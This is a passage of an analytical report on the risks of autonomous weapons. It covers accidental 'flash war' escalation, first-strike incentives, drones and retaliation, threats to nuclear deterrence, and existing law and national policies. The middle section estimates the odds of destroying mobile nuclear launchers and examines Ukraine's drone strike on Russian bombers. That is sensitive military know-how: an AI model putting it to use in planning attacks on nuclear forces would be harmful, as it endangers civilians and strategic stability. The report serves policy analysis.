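1. Faster reactions win fights, so armies remove the people who slow their weapons down.
2. In a crisis, opposing swarms operate close to each other, and each has a split second to react to signs of attack.
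3. One swarm's software misreads something harmless, such as a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame.
4. It counterattacks, since it might otherwise be destroyed before it can fire.
5. The other swarm reacts to a real attack, and fighting spreads before anyone understands what happened.

Testing could not rule out autonomous systems starting or widening a war, because opposing armies would not let each other test against their software. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the popular name for this outcome, a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash.

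On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. US regulators found that a large automated sell order had set off the fall in an already nervous market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts it sold and passed them rapidly back and forth, raising trading volume. The original program tied its sales to that volume, so it sold faster. An automatic five-second pause in trading gave buyers time to return.

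The crash is good evidence that programs from rival firms can produce a result none of their designers wanted. The comparison understates the danger of war in two ways. No authority can pause both armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. The sinking of a ship also can't be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades after the crash.

In other respects, the comparison with trading programs exaggerates the danger. Trading programs exchange orders almost instantly and never run out of them, while weapons have to travel and are soon used up. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, although a missile at 250 metres a second takes only 40 seconds. Trading programs are also built to trade with each other, but a weapon will respond to fire only if somebody has programmed it to.

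A smaller mishap, which Altmann and Sauer also cite, shows how such rules can combine. In 2011 an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon because two sellers had automated their prices. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round of changes therefore raised the price by about 27%, even though the first seller only wanted to be slightly cheaper.

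The same arithmetic applies to return fire. If one side fires a shots for every shot it receives, and the other fires b, then after n full rounds the intensity of the fighting has changed by a factor of

(ab)ⁿ

If one side fires back at a times the rate it receives and the other at b times, the fighting dies down when ab is less than 1 and grows when it is more than 1. If one side fires back at 0.9 times the rate it receives, which looks restrained, and its enemy at 1.3 times, the fighting grows by 17% a round and is almost five times as intense after ten rounds. Each side knows only its own rate, so neither can tell in advance whether the fighting will grow or die down.

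A possible remedy is for one side to let its software shoot down incoming missiles but not fire at whoever launched them. This makes *a* zero for attacks on the enemy, so the loop stops whatever the enemy's rule is. Phalanx, the ship-defence gun, works this way. Altmann and Sauer note that some existing systems automatically target the source of incoming fire, and these are much more dangerous in a crisis.

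The fourth step of Altmann and Sauer's argument is the weakest. An army is under pressure to use a weapon before it is destroyed only if losing it would matter, and they expect swarms to be cheap and disposable. An army that can tolerate losing 50 small drones can program them to scatter and wait for orders. The argument is stronger for drones that protect something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier, where a few seconds of hesitation could lead to thousands of deaths. The argument also requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge.

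The main experimental evidence for this route is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems in a conventional conflict, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially an enemy's attempts to de-escalate. For example, if an enemy captain slowly turns a ship away to offer a way out of a confrontation, software may record only that the ship is still in range.

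RAND calls its work exploratory, and the result comes from a single wargame. Because the organisers of any such game must decide how imaginary weapons react, it can't measure how often real ones would set each other off. It provides better evidence about how the players behaved, and they showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This resembles a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which works only if the other driver sees it. A change in a drone's software is invisible from outside, so the side that makes it may accept the danger without intimidating its opponent.

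### Pressure to strike first

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, explained in 1960 how two sides could start a war that neither wanted. In his example, an armed householder comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to and knows the other has the same fear.

Whether this fear leads to an attack depends on how much worse it is to be hit first. Let F be a country's expected losses if it strikes first, S its losses if the enemy does, and p the chance that the enemy is about to strike. If the alternative to an enemy attack is peace, waiting costs pS on average. Striking first therefore looks better when

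p > F/S

Suppose a country would lose 60 ships and aircraft if it struck first, and 80 if it waited and the enemy struck. It would have to be more than 75% sure of an attack for a first strike to make sense. If new weapons reduced the 60 to 20, that threshold would fall to 25%. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other of planning an attack. There is then no crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

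Altmann and Sauer think autonomous swarms would have this effect. Swarms can approach in radio silence and attack from many directions at once, which makes surprise more effective and defence harder. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that could fly as a group and adjust when some were lost. Drones of this size carry little explosive, but Altmann and Sauer point out that they could still kill political leaders or damage antennas and sensors. (The next section covers attacks on nuclear forces.)

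Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the automation-bias experiment, argued in 2019 that a government that expects to lose a war very quickly may escalate early or give its own weapons more authority, because it would have less time to negotiate or bring in reserves once fighting starts. It may do so even if the enemy's systems are slower than it fears.

Autonomy can also make a first strike less attractive. A surprise attack achieves more against a few valuable targets in known places, such as five airborne warning aircraft on one runway, than against 10,000 cheap drones in hundreds of sheds, because enough of the drones would survive to hit back. An air force that replaces a few large aircraft with many small ones may therefore make a crisis safer, even though each small one is more autonomous. The most dangerous combination is probably a large force of fast attack drones that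 depends on a handful of vulnerable radars and headquarters, since both sides would then have a reason to strike first.

Better warning also weakens the case for striking first. Lin-Greenberg describes "deterrence by detection", in which drones watch a rival's preparations so closely that the rival can't hope for surprise. In the formula, warning reduces S, because a country that sees an attack coming can move its aircraft and prepare its defences. If S falls from 80 to 30 while F stays at 20, the suspicion needed to justify a first strike rises from 25% to 67%.

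Warning also gives leaders time to check whether an alarm is false. By the earlier horizon calculation, putting a radar on an aircraft instead of a mast can add about 25 minutes of warning of a low-flying missile. Based on the third DASH experiment, planning software could save about another 18 minutes. A commander could use those 18 minutes to check the evidence, or could fire that much sooner. The enemy can't know which the commander will choose, so the same software could reassure the commander's side and alarm the enemy.

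### Arms racing and smaller wars

In an arms race, each side fields more or better weapons in response to the other's. Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race over autonomy because of its speed. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events moved faster than people could react. But Work also worried about an enemy "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". If two rival governments both reason this way, each removes human checks because the other might, and neither gains an advantage. In the patrol example, removing those checks could increase exchanges of fire from one every 500 days to one every 50.

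Secrecy makes the arms race harder to stop. Satellites can count missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, so a cautious government will tend to assume that a rival's drones are autonomous. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments publish the general capabilities of their autonomous weapons and disclose where they deploy them. This would reduce some of the guesswork, though rivals would still have to trust each other's claims about the software.

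The race between Russia and Ukraine, with faster attack drones on one side and better interceptors on the other, is good evidence that drone makers respond to each other within months. It is much weaker evidence that autonomy makes peacetime rivals more likely to fight, because the two countries were already at war and were competing mainly on the speed and price of aircraft. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns of a great deal of hype about how far AI will transform deterrence.

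Smaller wars can intensify the arms race by showing which weapons work. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and they think battlefield tests are likely to speed up competition in military AI. They add that the effect on the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

A small war can also widen by drawing in the great powers that support each side. Kempkey and colleagues express the chance of this as a product:

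rate of small wars × share that draw in great powers × share of those that escalate × share that diplomacy fails to calm

Kempkey and colleagues don't calculate a result from their formula, but it shows where autonomy could matter. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in many wars without fighting a major war against each other. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to decision times measured in hours, and partly to the distance between patrons and the forces they supported, which let patrons restrain their allies or deny involvement. Autonomous weapons could shorten decision times, but they could also make denial easier, because a crashed drone full of civilian electronics has no pilot to capture and show on television.

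### When no crew is at risk

Governments may start more confrontations if they don't expect to lose anyone. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower political thresholds for using force because they seem less risky to the country that sends them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues extend this to autonomous weapons. If machines replace soldiers, fewer families lose someone, so voters object less, and leaders can start wars they would otherwise avoid. Better target recognition would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a war with fewer civilian deaths is easier to defend in public.

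Most of this argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones. Autonomy adds to the temptation mainly by letting a government send more machines than it has pilots for.

The opposing view is that uncrewed systems also make a conflict easier to stop. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and tested it with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The scenarios were identical except that four teams learned the aircraft was a Predator drone, while three learned it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

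| What the team did or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew killed (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew, a low probability for such a small experiment. The drone teams worried about America's reputation but preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force to strikes. One Army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

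A survey of 158 American military officers gave a similar result. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even when the pilot in the crewed version was rescued. The officers therefore seem to have cared about the danger to a person as well as an actual death.

Two real shootdowns fit the pattern of states retaliating more strongly for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of a drone. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But states don't always retaliate when a crewed aircraft is shot down. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people aboard, and the United States assembled a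 large force but didn't attack.

The best-known case occurred on 20 June 2019, when Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. The aircraft cost about $130 million, far more than many crewed ones. President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone" and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack, which reportedly damaged Iran's ability to target oil tankers. The World (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, its loss didn't start a wider war.

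The loss of an unmanned aircraft can bring two countries very close to an exchange of fire. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump said he had called off retaliatory airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. It was easier for him to stop because no Americans had died, but another president, or Trump himself with a lower estimate of Iranian deaths, might have gone ahead.

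Restraint after each loss also has to be weighed against the number of losses. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, which describes a 2016 survey experiment, asks whether countries are more willing to send drones into danger, whether others are more willing to shoot them down, and whether the incidents escalate. The expected number of retaliations is the product of the three:

flights × chance of a shootdown × chance of retaliation

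Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could make retaliation more frequent even if each loss is less likely to provoke it. In an example with invented rates, a country makes 100 crewed flights near a rival each year, the rival shoots down 1% of them, and the country retaliates for half of those losses, or once every two years on average. If it switches to 1,000 drone flights, loses 5% of them, and retaliates for only 2% of the losses, it retaliates once a year on average. At the same drone rates but with fewer than 500 flights, it would retaliate less often than it did with crewed aircraft.

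Recent events suggest that flights and shootdowns do rise. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but didn't try to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that drones have made leaders willing to use force in more situations, but that the confrontations aren't necessarily escalating. In his book on the subject, he rejects the idea that drones prevent war. He also accepts that repeated losses could exhaust a government's patience, especially if it has few drones.

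Uncrewed systems may also be poor deterrents if nobody will retaliate for their loss. In RAND's wargame, crewed systems seemed better at deterring an enemy. A government that wants to protect an ally may therefore still have to put people at risk, and an attack on those people would be harder to ignore than an attack on machines.

Lin-Greenberg's experiments concern the loss of an unarmed aircraft, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when an armed one kills somebody. If a patrolling drone sinks a crewed boat by mistake, the government deciding whether to retaliate will have lost sailors rather than an aircraft.

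## Could these systems weaken nuclear deterrence?

Many strategists credit nuclear weapons with preventing a major war between the states that have them, since each could retaliate even after a devastating attack. Autonomous weapons could weaken this deterrence by destroying nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. Or they might hit a radar or aircraft that is also used to detect nuclear missiles, and so convince its owner that a nuclear strike is coming.

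### Why survivors matter more than totals

Deterrence by assured retaliation works only if each government expects that enough of its enemy's weapons would survive a first strike to devastate its own country. Ten missiles on a submarine that nobody can find therefore deter more than a hundred on one airfield. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the superpowers came to depend on this kind of deterrence. As the early American lead in numbers shrank, states built forces that could strike back after an attack, and from the 1960s neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war.

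Russia has about 330 land-based intercontinental missiles, 12 submarines with 192 missiles, and 58 strategic bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) lists 198 of the land-based missiles on mobile launchers, in seven divisions. Most of the others sit in concrete silos, which are easy to locate but very hard to destroy. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once found, but finding them is hard. Bombers are safe only if they take off in time.

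An attacker would have to defeat all of these at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that the attacker would also have to prevent launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones land. A small drone can't destroy a silo or search the deep ocean for submarines, so the weapons in earlier sections mainly threaten bombers, mobile launchers and the radars that provide warning.

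### Hunting a mobile launcher

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 paper from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argued that AI, drones and better data processing were making it easier for major powers to destroy moving targets, especially mobile missiles. Attacking a mobile missile takes four steps, and autonomy helps with some much more than others.

The attacker first has to find the launcher. Satellites and drones collect far more images than people can examine, but recognition software can search all of them. This is the best reason to think launchers are becoming less safe. But true targets are rare, as in the munitions example. Russia has 198 of these launchers among millions of lorries, and it can also use decoys, nets and shelters.

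Tracking a launcher is harder, because it can move soon after it is photographed. Satellites in low orbit pass out of view, cloud blocks cameras, and a drone following the launcher would have to survive over Russia for hours.

The weapon then has to reach the launcher before the launcher moves away. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon starts 500 kilometres away. A missile at 250 metres a second arrives in 33 minutes, by which time the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,550 square kilometres. A drone at 185 kilometres an hour takes 2.7 hours, and the circle grows to about 37,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Switzerland. Roads narrow the search, and a drone that can recognise launchers could look for this one when it arrives. But in the larger area it would also pass many more vehicles that it could mistake for a launcher.

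Destroying the launcher may be the easiest step, since it is a thin-skinned vehicle carrying a rocket. But air defences may stop the weapon, and the attacker has to know whether a damaged launcher can still fire.

If each step succeeds with probability q, the attacker destroys a given launcher with probability q⁴. Out of N launchers, the expected number of survivors is

N(1 − q⁴)

The table applies this to Russia's 198 launchers and to an invented state with 20.

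| Success at each step | Chance of destroying one launcher | Survivors out of 198 | Survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of the 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 68 | 7 | About 1 in 4,600 |
| 95% | 81% | 37 | 4 | 2% |
| 99% | 96% | 8 | Fewer than 1 | 45% |

Even at 99%, the chance of destroying all 198 launchers is about 1 in 2,900. Eight surviving launchers could carry about two dozen warheads, each several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and Russia would still have its submarines. The last column is based on the assumption that each launcher's fate is independent. If one satellite network finds either all of the launchers or none, destroying them all is more likely than the table shows.

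Governments with small arsenals therefore have much more to fear. One with 20 launchers might respond by building more, planning to fire earlier in a crisis, or letting local commanders fire without orders. All three make accidents more dangerous, and the government might take these steps even if the attacker's real success rate were only 90%, because it can't measure that rate.

Russia and Ukraine hunt each other's mobile launchers, but these are easier to find than launchers for intercontinental missiles. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and Russia now hunt each other’s missile crews* reports that Ukraine has destroyed vehicles of Russia's Iskander missile system because the missiles are hard to intercept in flight. Iskander crews fire often and work within reach of Ukrainian weapons, and each launch helps Ukraine locate them. A crew with intercontinental missiles can hide deep inside Russia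 and fire only once, by which time it is too late to stop it. Both sides also hunt launchers one at a time over months, whereas a disarming strike has to finish before the remaining crews disperse or fire.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

The best evidence that cheap drones can destroy nuclear forces is Ukraine's attack on four Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the nearest base about 470 kilometres from Ukraine and the farthest, Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000. Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones into Russia, and unwitting lorry drivers had driven them close to the bases. The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each and flew only the last few kilometres.

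Ukraine said its 117 drones struck more than 40 aircraft. American officials estimated that they hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). AviVector, a Ukrainian project with no obvious reason to understate the damage, later used satellite images to count seven Tu-95MS bombers destroyed in the attack, according to The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers remains* (2026). That count is consistent with the American estimate because it covers only one type of aircraft.

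Early reports credited artificial intelligence with much of this success. CSIS thinks software probably helped the pilots hit weak points, but it found no public confirmation that any drone attacked autonomously. Winberg is more sceptical in *We have the technology!*, an article in a Swedish military journal. He concludes from the videos that the drones followed planned routes with GPS and waited until pilots took over through the Russian mobile-phone network. He traces the claim that the targeting software was trained on museum aircraft to a social media account that gave no source.

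Janes, a defence publisher, quotes the Ukrainian security service as saying that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence" along a planned route. Following a route is a much simpler task than choosing a bomber, and the route could have ended where the planners expected a bomber to be. Winberg's account is more convincing because the videos support it. The attack therefore shows what surprise and cheap drones can do when autonomy plays only a minor role.

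Autonomy could still make a repeat easier. Winberg estimates that the operation needed more than 100 pilots, and Russia might have stopped it by blocking the phone network near its bases. Software that recognises parked bombers would remove the need for both the pilots and the network. Bombers are also relatively easy to recognise because they are huge, distinctive and often alone on open concrete.

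Russia responded mainly by moving its bombers. Nearly all its serviceable Tu-95MS bombers are now at Ukrainka, an air base in the Far East about 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base* reports that 10 of the larger Tu-160s are there too. The bombers must now fly much farther to attack Ukraine, which wears out aircraft that Russia stopped building in the early 1990s. The move also puts most of the force on one airfield, so drones launched near Ukrainka could destroy a larger share of it in one night.

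By October 2026, only 24 of the 55 Tu-95MS bombers that Russia had before the full-scale invasion were operational. The June attack destroyed only seven of the other 31 and damaged one. Russia lost three more in 2026, another has been damaged since 2022, and 19 are inactive or withdrawn, many probably because of their age.

None of this brought Russia close to losing its ability to retaliate. Bombers are the smallest part of its strategic force, and it keeps most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles. A country that relied on bombers alone would have been far worse off.

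### When a conventional attack resembles a nuclear one

The Tu-95MS fires conventional missiles at Ukraine and would fire nuclear ones in a larger war. Specialists call such overlap entanglement. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, is mainly concerned with radars, satellites and communication links that serve both kinds of operation. James Acton, a nuclear-policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, argues that an enemy would have good conventional reasons to attack them, and that their owner could respond with nuclear threats or even nuclear weapons for any of three reasons:

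- **Crisis instability.** The owner fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces, so it uses them first.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** The attacker wants to win a conventional battle, but the owner thinks the attacker is blinding it before a nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The owner plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they launch. It needs its sensors and links to do this, so it may act before it loses them.

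Acton later added that the United States could not deprive China or Russia of their ability to retaliate. The third danger remains because leaders in a crisis may not understand how badly a plan to do so would work.

In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) expects new weapons to increase the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces. For example, satellites that watch for nuclear launches would also be the best way to detect the launch of conventional long-range gliders. An army that wanted its gliders to arrive undetected would have a reason to attack those satellites. China may also be moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, at least in a crisis, which would make any attack on its warning system more alarming.

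Airborne warning aircraft are entangled too. CNAS wants the American ones to direct fighters in a war with China and to watch for cruise missiles where radar coverage of the United States has gaps. Radar can't reveal whether a cruise missile carries a nuclear warhead. If China shot down several of these aircraft near Taiwan, the United States would have fewer to watch its own coasts. Still, the main American warning of a nuclear attack comes from satellites and large ground radars, so losing one aircraft over the Pacific would look much less like preparation for a nuclear strike than losing a warning satellite.

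Autonomous weapons could make an unintended attack on nuclear forces or their warning radars more likely. A munition that searches for radar signals has no information about whether a radar is used for nuclear warning. Planners can protect a large fixed radar by keeping the search area away from it. Mobile launchers are much harder to exclude, including launchers for missiles such as China's DF-26, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Planning software could also add to the risk if it ranks targets only by their value in the conventional battle. A dual-use radar may rank near the top because it can detect incoming attacks, but hitting it is dangerous because nuclear warning depends on the same ability.

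### Four attacks that did not escalate

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Ukraine also appears to have attacked another at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, without success. Both radars are part of the system that would detect an American nuclear attack. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition on Ukraine’s Using*, points out that the Armavir radar could see only a small part of the war zone and that the Orsk radar was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine.

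Russia's published doctrine allowed nuclear use after a conventional attack on its nuclear command system, and this covered the attacks on its radars. American officials were worried about the attacks, and one said that damage to such radars could harm strategic stability between the two countries, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia did not visibly respond. Acton suggests that it was embarrassed, and that its remaining radars probably limited the harm.

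The third case, the bomber attack of June 2025, also passed without nuclear use. In the fourth, Iran damaged a large American-made warning radar in Qatar on the first day of the 2026 war. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports damage to at least one of the radar's three faces. Photographs that The Aviationist (2026) published in April are consistent with that account but don't show whether the radar still worked.

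These cases support an objection to Acton's theory. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that states have previously struck systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. It adds that such systems may strengthen deterrence, because an attacker can't be sure how many of its targets are nuclear and may decide that hitting any of them is too risky. Ukraine evidently did not consider the risk too great, even though Russia's doctrine contained an explicit threat.

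The four cases are still a weak test of Acton's argument, which concerns a war between two nuclear powers in which the country destroying the radar also has missiles ready to launch. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so neither could have been preparing a nuclear strike. Russia would have had reason to fear one only if it believed that Washington had ordered the attack on Armavir, and the United States had no such reason to fear Iran.

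Four cases are also too few to reveal a small risk. If each attack had carried a 10% chance of nuclear escalation, there would still have been a 66% chance that none of them escalated. The record makes it hard to believe that such attacks usually lead to nuclear war, but it is too short to tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Even 1% would be very high for an event that could kill millions of people.

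Acton also warns that a country that has lost some radars may trust its remaining radars less and be readier to believe a false alarm in the next crisis. He therefore thinks even Russia's enemies should want its warning system to be reliable. TWZ similarly points out that a country with fewer radars has fewer ways to check whether a reported missile is real.

### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to assess the alarm, and he told his superiors that it was false. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

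Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm or waited for ground radars, so he may not have prevented a war. But the false alarm came at a bad time, because Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

He doubted the warning because of information that the satellites didn't provide. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with hundreds. He also didn't fully trust the system, which was new. Ground radars had detected nothing, although it was early for them to detect a real missile.

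Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, can express his reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American attack that day, that the system was certain to detect one, and that it gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After the alarm, the odds of a real attack would be about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Suppose also that only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, compared with half of false alarms. The odds would then fall by a factor of 50, and the probability of an attack would drop to about 0.2%.

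Software can do this arithmetic faster than any officer, but getting the right inputs is difficult. An automated warning system would need a model of what a real attack looks like, and there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from. It would need accurate estimates of its own errors, even in conditions its designers had never considered, such as that night's alignment of satellite, sun and cloud. Above all, it would need sensors that don't fail together, because ten programs using data from the same satellite would all have reported the same five missiles.

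Some of this is achievable, and automated cross-checks between different satellites could have caught the error of 1983. People also can't be relied on to doubt a false alarm. Petrov later said he had been far from certain, and another officer might have passed the alarm on, as the experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest many people would. A good warning system would therefore use software to look for reasons an alarm might be false, and leave a person with enough time and authority to reject it.

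### Promises to keep people in control

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, an American law made it policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a presidential nuclear order.

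Russia is not known to have made a comparable public pledge. North Korea moved in the other direction in 2022 with a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law ties nuclear use to the kind of damage that an entangled attack could cause, though it doesn't say that a machine would give the order.

Existing pledges mostly concern the final decision, but software can shape that decision long before a leader makes it. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* finds that AI already contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command systems, though the details are secret. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through shared, AI-assisted networks includes nuclear command and communications. The word "informing" in the American statement should cover some of this, but somebody has to decide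 which information is critical. The promise made by Biden and Xi would be kept even if a president had six minutes to respond to a software-generated warning and no way to check whether it was true.

Outsiders cannot verify these promises, because satellites cannot detect a human approval step inside a command centre. The promises also apply only to a country's own nuclear weapons. A country would not break them if its autonomous drone selected and destroyed another country's nuclear bomber or warning radar with a conventional explosive.

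## What rules limit these systems, and could tighter ones hold?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies to them, and some governments and AI companies have added their own rules. Diplomats have discussed a treaty for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for another two years.

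### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, places duties on states and people. The main duties for those carrying out an attack are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Most states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and must spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A military radar is always a military objective, but many objects change status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then civilians again. Software that recognises a bus by its shape can't detect these changes.

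Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who sends a weapon to search an area has to make this comparison before knowing where it will strike. Suppose an enemy vehicle is equally likely to be in any of ten places. Nine have no civilians, and in the tenth a strike would kill 20 people in a clinic. The average is two deaths, which the commander might accept for an important target, even though a pilot who saw the vehicle beside the clinic would probably have to hold fire.

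Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, and cancel the attack if they learn that the target is protected. If a drone has no radio link, nobody can cancel its attack, so lawyers disagree about whether such an attack can comply with this rule. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists the questions that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the UN expert talks, put to delegates, including whether people always need direct control while a system selects and engages a target, or can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The answer probably depends on the place, because control beforehand may be enough over empty sea but not over a town.

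Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out that Article 36 of the protocol also requires many states to review whether the law would prohibit a new weapon's use before they adopt it. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Retraining can change what a weapon's software recognises, so a review of one version may not hold for the next.

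It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, discusses the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators "selected a target category, not a victim", while international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A court would struggle to convict a commander for deaths that nobody foresaw, but a prosecutor could examine the human decision to attack a petrol station in a city without knowing what the software detected. A state is also responsible for violations by its forces even if no individual is guilty. Responsibility is hardest to assign when people aim a weapon lawfully and it then does something they could not have predicted.

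All these duties also apply to people who attack on the advice of battle-management software, although most definitions of an autonomous weapon don't cover the software itself. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare", so a government could use it to review software that assigns targets. Diplomats mostly discuss such software in separate forums on military AI, which have produced voluntary declarations. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warns that states may be missing a chance to align those discussions with the ones on autonomous weapons. In the earlier airliner scenario, a treaty limited to weapons would cover the jet that fired but might not cover the software that wrongly labelled the airliner hostile.

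### What five governments say they will do

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is one of the most detailed national policies. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It enforces this requirement mainly by having senior officials approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces receive it.

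Some weapons don't need this approval. They include weapons with a human on the loop that defend a ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as Phalanx does, provided they don't select people as targets. The deputy secretary can also waive the approval if there is an urgent military need.

The directive also sets technical conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for further instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link may attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. An uncrewed jet in that category could therefore finish an attack its pilot had ordered, but could not start another.

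These are internal rules, so the Pentagon can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. The 2023 text is still the best guide to current policy, because the 2026 update does not appear to be public.

| Government | Stated policy | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgment and senior approval | Any autonomous weapon that officials approve or exempt |
| China | A ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, as it narrowly defines them | Weapons that a person can stop, or that don't learn |
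| Russia | Existing law is enough | Any autonomous weapon that Russia considers lawful |
| Ukraine | A human makes the final decision on targets and engagement | Tests of drones that select their own targets |
| France | A human must remain in the decision-making loop | Weapons with some autonomy under human command |

Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reports that France has long distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it renounces, from partially autonomous ones, which it is willing to develop.

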